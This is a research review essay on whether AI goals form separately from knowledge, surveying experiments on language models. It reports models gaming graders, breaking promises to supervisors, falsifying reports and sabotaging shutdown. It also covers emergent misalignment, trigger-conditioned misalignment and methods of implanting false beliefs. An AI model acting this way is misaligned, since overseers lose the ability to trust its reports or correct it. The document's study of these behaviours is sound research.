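The planner uses the same predictions for both growers, but opens the gate for the rice grower and shuts it for the wheat grower. If it learns that a ditch also lets water in, it can block the ditch as well as shut the gate, which cuts the chance of a flood from 20 to 2 per cent. This helps the wheat grower. But if an engineer has installed the wheat grower's goal on a rice field by mistake, the rice's chance of getting water falls by the same amount. Ngo and colleagues make the general point that better predictions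 can do harm when the goal is wrong.

Developers train a language model as a single network rather than building it from two such parts. They first train it to predict the next word in a mass of text, then adjust it with human feedback and other rewards. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that, as a result, nobody can be sure what such a system is optimising, if it is optimising anything.

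### Three claims about an AI's goals

People who say that an AI's goals are separate from its knowledge may mean any of three things:

- Possibility: a system of almost any ability could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
- Description: it is useful to describe a system by a set of beliefs and a separate set of goals.
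- Formation: training settles a system's goals independently of what the system learns about the world.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A child could in principle combine any native language with any religion, and a census can usefully record the two in separate columns. But children in Lisbon tend to acquire Portuguese and Catholicism together, from the same parents and schools. This shows that language and religion are not formed independently, but not that a Portuguese-speaking Buddhist is impossible or that the census should stop recording the two separately.

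The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the possibility claim the orthogonality thesis, after axes at right angles. The thesis doesn't guarantee that a description in terms of beliefs and desires will fit an AI. Bostrom allows for a highly capable system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to either, though its builders could still direct it at any given goal. Even a description that fits is no evidence of how the AI's goals formed, because Savage's theorem applies to consistent choices whatever their origin.

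### What the orthogonality thesis requires

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A system could be extremely intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He admits some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build.

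David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom draws support from this view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a system might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

Critics have objected that moral reasoning and general intelligence develop together, so a superintelligent system would see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile aim. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that a system can understand morality without caring about it. A system whose only final goal was paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics and still have no reason to change its goal, since changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without feeling some motivation to do it.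 Dung answers that, on their view, the paperclip maker would not be making sincere moral judgements, but it could still kill people to make paperclips.

According to Dung, a critic would have to show that a system can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, at least for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Developers can train such systems to pursue almost any reward they specify. For example, some game-playing programs have become very good at going in circles to collect points. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for the ability to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If a system could acquire that ability only through training that also made it honest, for example, then the way its goals form would limit which goals it could have. Otherwise, facts about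 how goals form describe only one way to produce an intelligent system, and the thesis still holds if any other way leads to different goals.

### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

A utility function can describe a system's choices even if no part of the system corresponds to it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether one could describe the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made each model choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so that

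chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The value models gave a gamble also came closer to the average value of its prizes, weighted by probability. This held even when the models supplied the probabilities themselves. The value they gave to a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028, for example, roughly matched the weighted average of the values they gave to individual candidates winning. This result is the best evidence for the description claim because it involves beliefs as well as utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting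 to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had similar utilities, and suggested overlapping training text as the reason. If so, the same text that makes models capable also gives them similar values. That would count against the formation claim, even though the rest of the study supports the description claim.

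The most disputed result is that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked it to compare lives in the same 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others when the scale had no neutral option, but when they added "No preference", it gave that answer for every pair. They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the form of the question, much as psychologists concluded about people's preferences between bets. But if GPT-4o had been wholly indifferent, its forced answers should have averaged out to no ranking. This suggests that something produced the ranking, though it may have little influence when nobody forces a choice.

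A fitted ranking may also fail to predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models and predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back as a test. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The models could therefore write better, but the promise of an outcome they ranked highly didn't lead them to. Work for harmful causes did get worse, so the promised outcome can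 make a difference.

Bowles's standard for people was that a preference should carry over to new situations. By a similar standard, these rankings look more like a pattern in one kind of answer than general motives.

Other researchers doubt that a single ranking can describe even a model's simple choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked the model GPT-OSS 20B whom a runaway car should kill. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. If a model follows each of the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B a third of the time, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

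Across seven models and four tasks, mixtures often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues offer the mixture only as a description of the choices, not of what happens inside the model. Their statistical test assumes that every option is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary, which would account for some of the irregularities but not the cycle with the athlete. The models Chawla and colleagues tested were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models. The irregularities also appeared when models compared city populations, so they are not specific to values.

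*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in models' estimates of what other people want. If a model estimates that a person would pay £30 for a kettle and £50 for a toaster, it should also estimate that she would pay £20 to swap the kettle for the toaster. No single utility function fitted the models' estimates. The inconsistency may lie in the model's beliefs about the person rather than in any goal of its own.

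### Values learned together with knowledge

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models because they absorb values together with knowledge. A model learns to continue text that people have written. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will probably continue with something like "evil", because that is how people usually write about killing. The same probabilities reflect what people believe and what they approve of. Heylighen therefore thinks that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose making paperclips out of people.

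Heylighen is probably right about where the values come from, and the similarity between large models' utilities fits his account. But a model that can predict what people condemn may know their values without holding them, like Dung's paperclip maker with its papers on ethics. Models also learn from crime novels and propaganda, so they can continue a villain's speech as well as a judge's. Heylighen accepts that a model's answers to different prompts may seem to imply inconsistent values. Later training can also change which values appear. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that, after being trained to write insecure code, also suggested hiring an assassin to solve a marital problem.

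Heylighen's next premise is that intelligence needs values to work. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. This is a version of the frame problem in AI. An intelligent system must ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen argues that it needs values to identify what is relevant.

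A system needs some way to tell what is relevant, but the example of the planner at the river gate suggests that this doesn't require good goals. Whether the planner serves the rice grower or the wheat grower, it has to track the gate, the ditch and the rain, and can ignore the colour of the farmhouse. Two opposite goals can therefore share most of the same filter for relevance, which consists largely of knowledge about what affects the water.

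Heylighen adds that no system could list and remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips. That is true, but a system would only need to deal with the few obstacles most likely to stop it. Bostrom argues that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. His argument requires only that these steps improve their chances of achieving their goals, not that they find a perfect plan.

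The remaining premise is that AI systems have no drives of their own. Animals evolved to keep themselves alive and compete for resources, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness. This difference is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want power the way a would-be emperor does. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct, because a system with a goal for next year has a reason to keep running until then. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

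Heylighen also warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. If the copies varied and the best replicators spread, he thinks they could evolve values that conflict with ours and might compete with people for electricity. Such agents would be intelligent and have goals unlike ours, so in giving this warning he assumes the possibility claim. His argument is better evidence against the formation claim, as applied to language models trained with current methods.

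Even if an AI acquires values along with knowledge, those values may not be good. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded a system for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key helped the system get more reward. When the researchers later made keys plentiful, the system kept skilfully collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned both how to get keys and to pursue them from the same experience. In a more worrying example from Heylighen, training models to please their users can make the models encourage people's delusions.

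A goal is also not bad just because training produced it, and better training might produce a better one. The fact that models learn goals and knowledge together therefore does not settle whether they are dangerous. Learning them together could make a bad goal harder to remove, because developers might damage useful knowledge in the process.

### Starting from something other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on one scale. Much AI research instead assumes that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or of many people combined. If a woman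 turns down a job because taking it would be disloyal to a friend, a ranking of jobs records her decision but not her reason. An assistant that knew only the ranking could not tell what she would do if the friend released her from the obligation.

It is also hard to infer preferences from behaviour. Researchers often assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of the option),

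where β measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers. But if β and all the utilities change sign, the probabilities stay the same. Someone who usually picks what she likes best therefore looks the same as someone who usually picks what she likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd one. Ruth's bets on the weather raised the same kind of problem, with probabilities in place of β.

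Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system can be rational without maximising expected utility, and that developers could build tools whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't fit any overall utility function. They also propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A tutoring system, for example, might make a pupil attempt a problem even when the pupil would prefer to see the answer.

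This is a good argument against assuming that every capable system must have a single utility function. It is less clearly an argument against supplying goals from outside, because people would still have to choose the standards for a tutor and find a way to train a system to follow them. Leibo and colleagues' pattern-completion theory challenges the description claim more directly, because it holds that wants and beliefs enter a decision in the same form.

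### Is training like a school?

If models acquire goals and knowledge together, training affects them somewhat as Bowles and Gintis thought schools affect children. None of these researchers makes the comparison, and it holds only in part. Schools and training both reward some behaviour and not other behaviour, and both teach facts and values together. Children and models may also behave well only for show. Ngo and colleagues warn that a model that can tell when people are checking it could exploit flaws in its rewards when they are not.

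An important difference is that developers choose a model's training text and rewards, whereas nobody designed the labour markets that drew Peruvian villagers away from their communal work. Hadfield and Koh point out that people could get better terms by giving an AI negotiator preferences that would be hard to find in a human one, such as little desire to reach a deal. But they also compare a reward to an incomplete contract, since nobody can specify in advance what a system should do in every situation. Developers still have to find out what goals the training has produced.

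Training also acts more directly than a fine. Parents respond to a fine according to how they interpret it, whereas a training reward changes a network's parameters (the numbers inside it) whether or not the network represents the reward. The evidence on crowding out is therefore a poor guide to how rewards affect models. Developers usually freeze the parameters before releasing a model. Its behaviour can still change with what it reads in a conversation, but it won't gradually become more passive through its work, as Karasek's Swedish workers did.

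Finally, developers can train two exact copies of a model on material that differs in only one respect, whereas Kohn could not put the same man in two different jobs. If the copies then consistently answer the same questions differently, the difference must come from the training. The copies may differ in what they predict or in what they pursue, but researchers can then give both the same new information and see whether they still choose differently.

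## Experiments that vary the beliefs or goals of language models

Economists can rarely change what someone believes while holding her wants fixed, or the reverse. Researchers can come much closer to doing this with language models by training copies of the same model differently. They need such experiments because even a complete record of a system's behaviour doesn't show what it is trying to achieve.

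### What a record of behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as having two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and a planner p turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is what the agent would do in every possible situation, then any pair for which

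p(R) = π

is a possible explanation of its behaviour.

Suppose an automatic gate opens every morning and lets a river flood a field. At least four explanations fit.

| What the controller wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| a flooded field | it takes the best action |
| a dry field | it takes the worst action |
| an open gate, whatever happens to the field | it takes the best action |
| nothing | it opens the gate regardless |

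Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows everything the agent would do, so more observation can't help.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A programmer can turn the competent controller that wants a flood into the perverse one that wants a dry field by adding two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. An explanation in which the controller wants nothing may be shorter than both, since it only has to specify the behaviour. A sensible account of a person would be longer still, because it would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price she will pay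 for chocolate, and how much it changes the price she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

People constantly attribute goals to one another and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what behaviour is reasonable. Anyone who studies a model's goals needs a similar assumption, such as that the model is fairly good at getting what it pursues. This assumption rules out the controller that always takes the worst action, but not the one that cares only about opening the gate. To test for the latter, an engineer could convince the controller that the channel behind the gate is blocked and see whether it still opens the gate.

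### Implanting a belief

Researchers can try to implant a belief in a language model with synthetic document fine-tuning. They describe a world in which some claim is true, have a language model turn the description into thousands of invented articles, textbooks and memos, and train the model under study on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this implants a belief in *Believe It or Not*, using 24 false claims. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that really believes this should use the higher temperature when writing software for an oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

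Most of the implanted beliefs passed tests of this kind. Models also kept them when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate, but often abandoned beliefs that the researchers had only stated in a prompt. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

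The cake example clearly separates beliefs from tastes. The model writes different software because its belief about ovens is different, and there is no reason to think that its goals for the cake have changed.

### Does the model try to please its grader?

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model that tries to do what its developers intend will usually get the same scores as one that tries to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved partway through training. The training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

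One copy of each checkpoint read documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Another copy read documents with the roles reversed. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but not how AI systems behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

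| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

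The experiment relies on describing a model's beliefs and goals separately. Ruth's bets on the weather revealed only the product of her odds and the value of a dollar, but here the researchers change the belief themselves and see how much behaviour changes with it. They gave both checkpoints the same documents, so if both came to believe the same things about the grader, they must differ in how much weight they give its wishes. In that case, training aimed at ability also changed what the model pursued, which counts against the formation claim, that training settles goals independently of what a system learns.

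The late checkpoint may simply have absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Between the early and late checkpoints, the model moved towards the grader in all three pairings that included it, and changed much less in the others. This also makes it unlikely that the model was only defying OpenAI's leadership. Better absorption is harder to rule out, because if it only strengthens existing preferences, a model with no preference between users and leadership would not change in that pairing. Højmark and colleagues examined that explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the trend.

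Training may also have changed whether the model believes it is being graded. In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and then broke its promise. If the early checkpoint was less likely to think that anyone was grading it, the two could care equally about grades and still behave differently. Researchers could check this by convincing both that a grader will score the task. If the early checkpoint then followed the grader as closely as the late one, training would have changed mainly what the model believes about its situation.

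Even if the late checkpoint cares more about the grader, pleasing it need not be a final goal. A model might seek high scores for their own sake, or to stop developers from modifying it, and the method doesn't distinguish these. The trend also comes from a single training run. But when the researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, it identified that authority in most tests. It also gave a plausible result for a version of gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one point of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one.

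### Narrow lessons that spread

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's belief to learn about its goal. In other experiments, researchers train a model to behave in one way and check whether its other behavior changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

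By Bowles's test, the training had changed more than a coding habit, because its effects carried over to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a class on security. That model showed no broad misalignment in their tests. The code was identical, so the difference must come from what the requests implied about the assistant that wrote it.

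Later work makes the result harder to classify. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate was 25 per cent when it was told to format its answers as Python code. They trained another model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These models have something like a situation-dependent preference, which Bowles's test would miss if researchers looked only at situations without the cue.

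Perhaps harmful training, such as training on insecure code, only switches the model to a character it could already play, rather than creating a new motive. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence for this. It identifies a pattern of activity inside a model that was present before the harmful training and is shared by bad examples from four unrelated fields. When the researchers suppressed the pattern during training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to none. When they added it to a model that had received no harmful training, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers became misaligned.

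A single villainous persona doesn't explain every result, though. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of harmful material. Of the resulting models that behaved badly, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise argues that a shift between characters is only part of the explanation. For someone who relies on the model, a change of character may still matter as much as a change of goal, because if the character persists across most conversations, the model acts on that character's aims.

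### Stating what it does not believe

Training a model on harmless falsehoods can also make it misaligned on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport. In arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent after training on slightly wrong solutions to over 60 per cent after training on the most absurd ones. Across all four subjects, the less the model had believed the wrong answers, the more misaligned it became.

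They then implanted single false facts about recent events in two ways. In one, they instructed the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They then trained the model on the answers it wrote under each instruction, with the instructions removed. Both methods taught the model to state the same falsehood, but the coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it usually came to believe the story, whereas after the bare instruction it more often still represented the truth while asserting the falsehood.

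This complicates attempts to change a model's beliefs without changing its goals. Developers who update a fact could also be training the model to say things it doesn't believe, and so to take on the character of a liar. But disbelief can't fully explain the misalignment, because the coherent story caused less of it even at the same measured level of belief. The two sets of answers also differed in wording. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test synthetic document fine-tuning, so their results don't show that Højmark and colleagues' documents had such side effects, but they are a reason to check.

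### The same behaviour under another description

If misalignment spreads because of what examples imply about the assistant, developers might limit it by describing the examples differently. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction during training that asked for the unwanted trait, then removed it afterwards. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. When examples of insecure code began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. Instructions that didn't mention the trait had no such effect.

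Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of it the model shows after training.

Inoculation resembles crowding out, though none of these researchers makes the comparison. The fine at the Haifa day-care centres may have changed what parents thought lateness meant, and Swiss participants complied better with mild fines when they had voted for them. Similarly, the same training example can leave a model with different dispositions depending on the request that comes before it. In both cases, the effect of an incentive or a lesson depends on both the behaviour it targets and how people or models interpret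 that behaviour. But crowding out weakens a good motive that people already have, while inoculation stops a bad trait from spreading.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether changing a model's beliefs about reward hacking has the same effect as an instruction during training that presents it as acceptable. Researchers trained a model on documents until it believed that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. The model maintained this view under hostile questioning and in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But misalignment still spread once the model learned to hack. The instruction prevented this spread, keeping misalignment close to the level of models that had never hacked. So the spread doesn't seem to depend simply on whether the model thinks hacking is wrong, unless the implanted belief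 was too shallow to affect what it learned.

Inoculation may also hide a trait that developers think they have prevented. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, behaved well when tested without an instruction. But it gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model.

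### Goals that arrive with a character

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, show how trying to add a goal to a model without changing its beliefs can go wrong. They invented three characters with two traits each. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

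Hahm and colleagues trained two models on documents about these characters, mixed with ordinary web text. At first, the models rarely or never showed the traits when asked about them. The researchers then trained each model on just one trait, such as an interest in quantum mechanics. The other trait appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and the character. Models not trained on the documents learned only the trait they were directly trained on. After training on an interest in chemistry, which the documents had not linked to conquest, one of the models expressed the wish to conquer in only 10 per cent of responses.

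The links can also form chains. When a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendship and recommends whisky, training on the rubber-duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky 64 per cent of the time. No document mentioned both the duck style and whisky.

In these experiments, the goal that training adds depends on the text the model was given earlier. Two models could behave identically, get the same harmless training and end up with different goals. That is strong evidence against the formation claim, at least for models of this kind. It doesn't refute the possibility claim, that almost any ability can go with almost any final goal. In a further experiment, Hahm and colleagues first trained the model against wanting to conquer others. It then learned an interest in quantum mechanics without learning that wish.

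One could describe all this without mentioning goals. The documents taught the model facts about Quanquer, and the later training led it to answer as Quanquer would. This reading is supported by the finding that, after the documents and with no further training, the model talked of conquest in 47 per cent of responses when it was merely instructed to show an interest in quantum mechanics. The researchers also judged only the model's answers to ten questions per trait, and a model that announces a plan to subjugate humanity may do nothing to carry it out. Finally, the documents made the link unusually easy to learn. Their brief specified that ordinary AI assistants have no lasting interest in quantum mechanics, so such an interest was some evidence that the model was not an ordinary assistant.

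### Reading about AI

Real training text contains many characters that a model might treat as similar to itself, including the AI systems of science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. In two versions, about 1 per cent of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The researchers then gave each model scenarios that required a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

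| What the model read about AI | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| added stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and they also changed behaviour in scenarios that no invented document had covered. Their effect persisted after all the models had received the same later training in following instructions and behaving safely. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with examples of well-behaved AI. The bad examples had no similar lasting effect, and after the later training, the model trained with them behaved better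 than the one trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues designed the scenarios to measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave, so the stories may have changed only the model's beliefs about AI assistants. But a language model plays an AI assistant partly by predicting what such an assistant would say next, so those beliefs affect how it behaves. Leibo and colleagues proposed much the same about people. Researchers could test how much the effect depends on the role by having the model play a human clerk in the same scenarios. If the stories changed only its beliefs about AI, it should make much the same choices as a clerk that it would have made without the stories.

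### Views that shift in conversation

All these experiments except those that use prompts alter a model's parameters. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, left the parameters unchanged and recorded models' answers before and after a long exchange. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers on political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures. Geng and colleagues call these answers beliefs, but many, such as a view on banning single-use plastics, are preferences that rest partly on factual beliefs.

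The models also did tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position. These choices shifted too, in 40.6 per cent of cases for GPT-5 after the debates, but not always by as much as the stated views. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views changed early in the conversation, while actions kept changing as it grew longer. An auditor who relied on either measure alone would therefore misjudge how much the model had changed.

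Models probably change their minds less easily in general than these debates suggest, because Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which two models had given opposite answers. GPT-5 may have revised a belief in response to a good argument, as a person might, or it may have agreed because that had become the natural way to continue the conversation. Researchers could test this by replacing the arguments with bad ones of the same length and tone. If the model still changed its answers as often, the quality of the arguments had little effect.

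Whatever the explanation, a new conversation starts from the original parameters, so the shift is more like a preference that depends on the situation than a lasting change. That is less reassuring for an assistant that keeps notes between conversations, since it can carry the text that caused the shift into later work.
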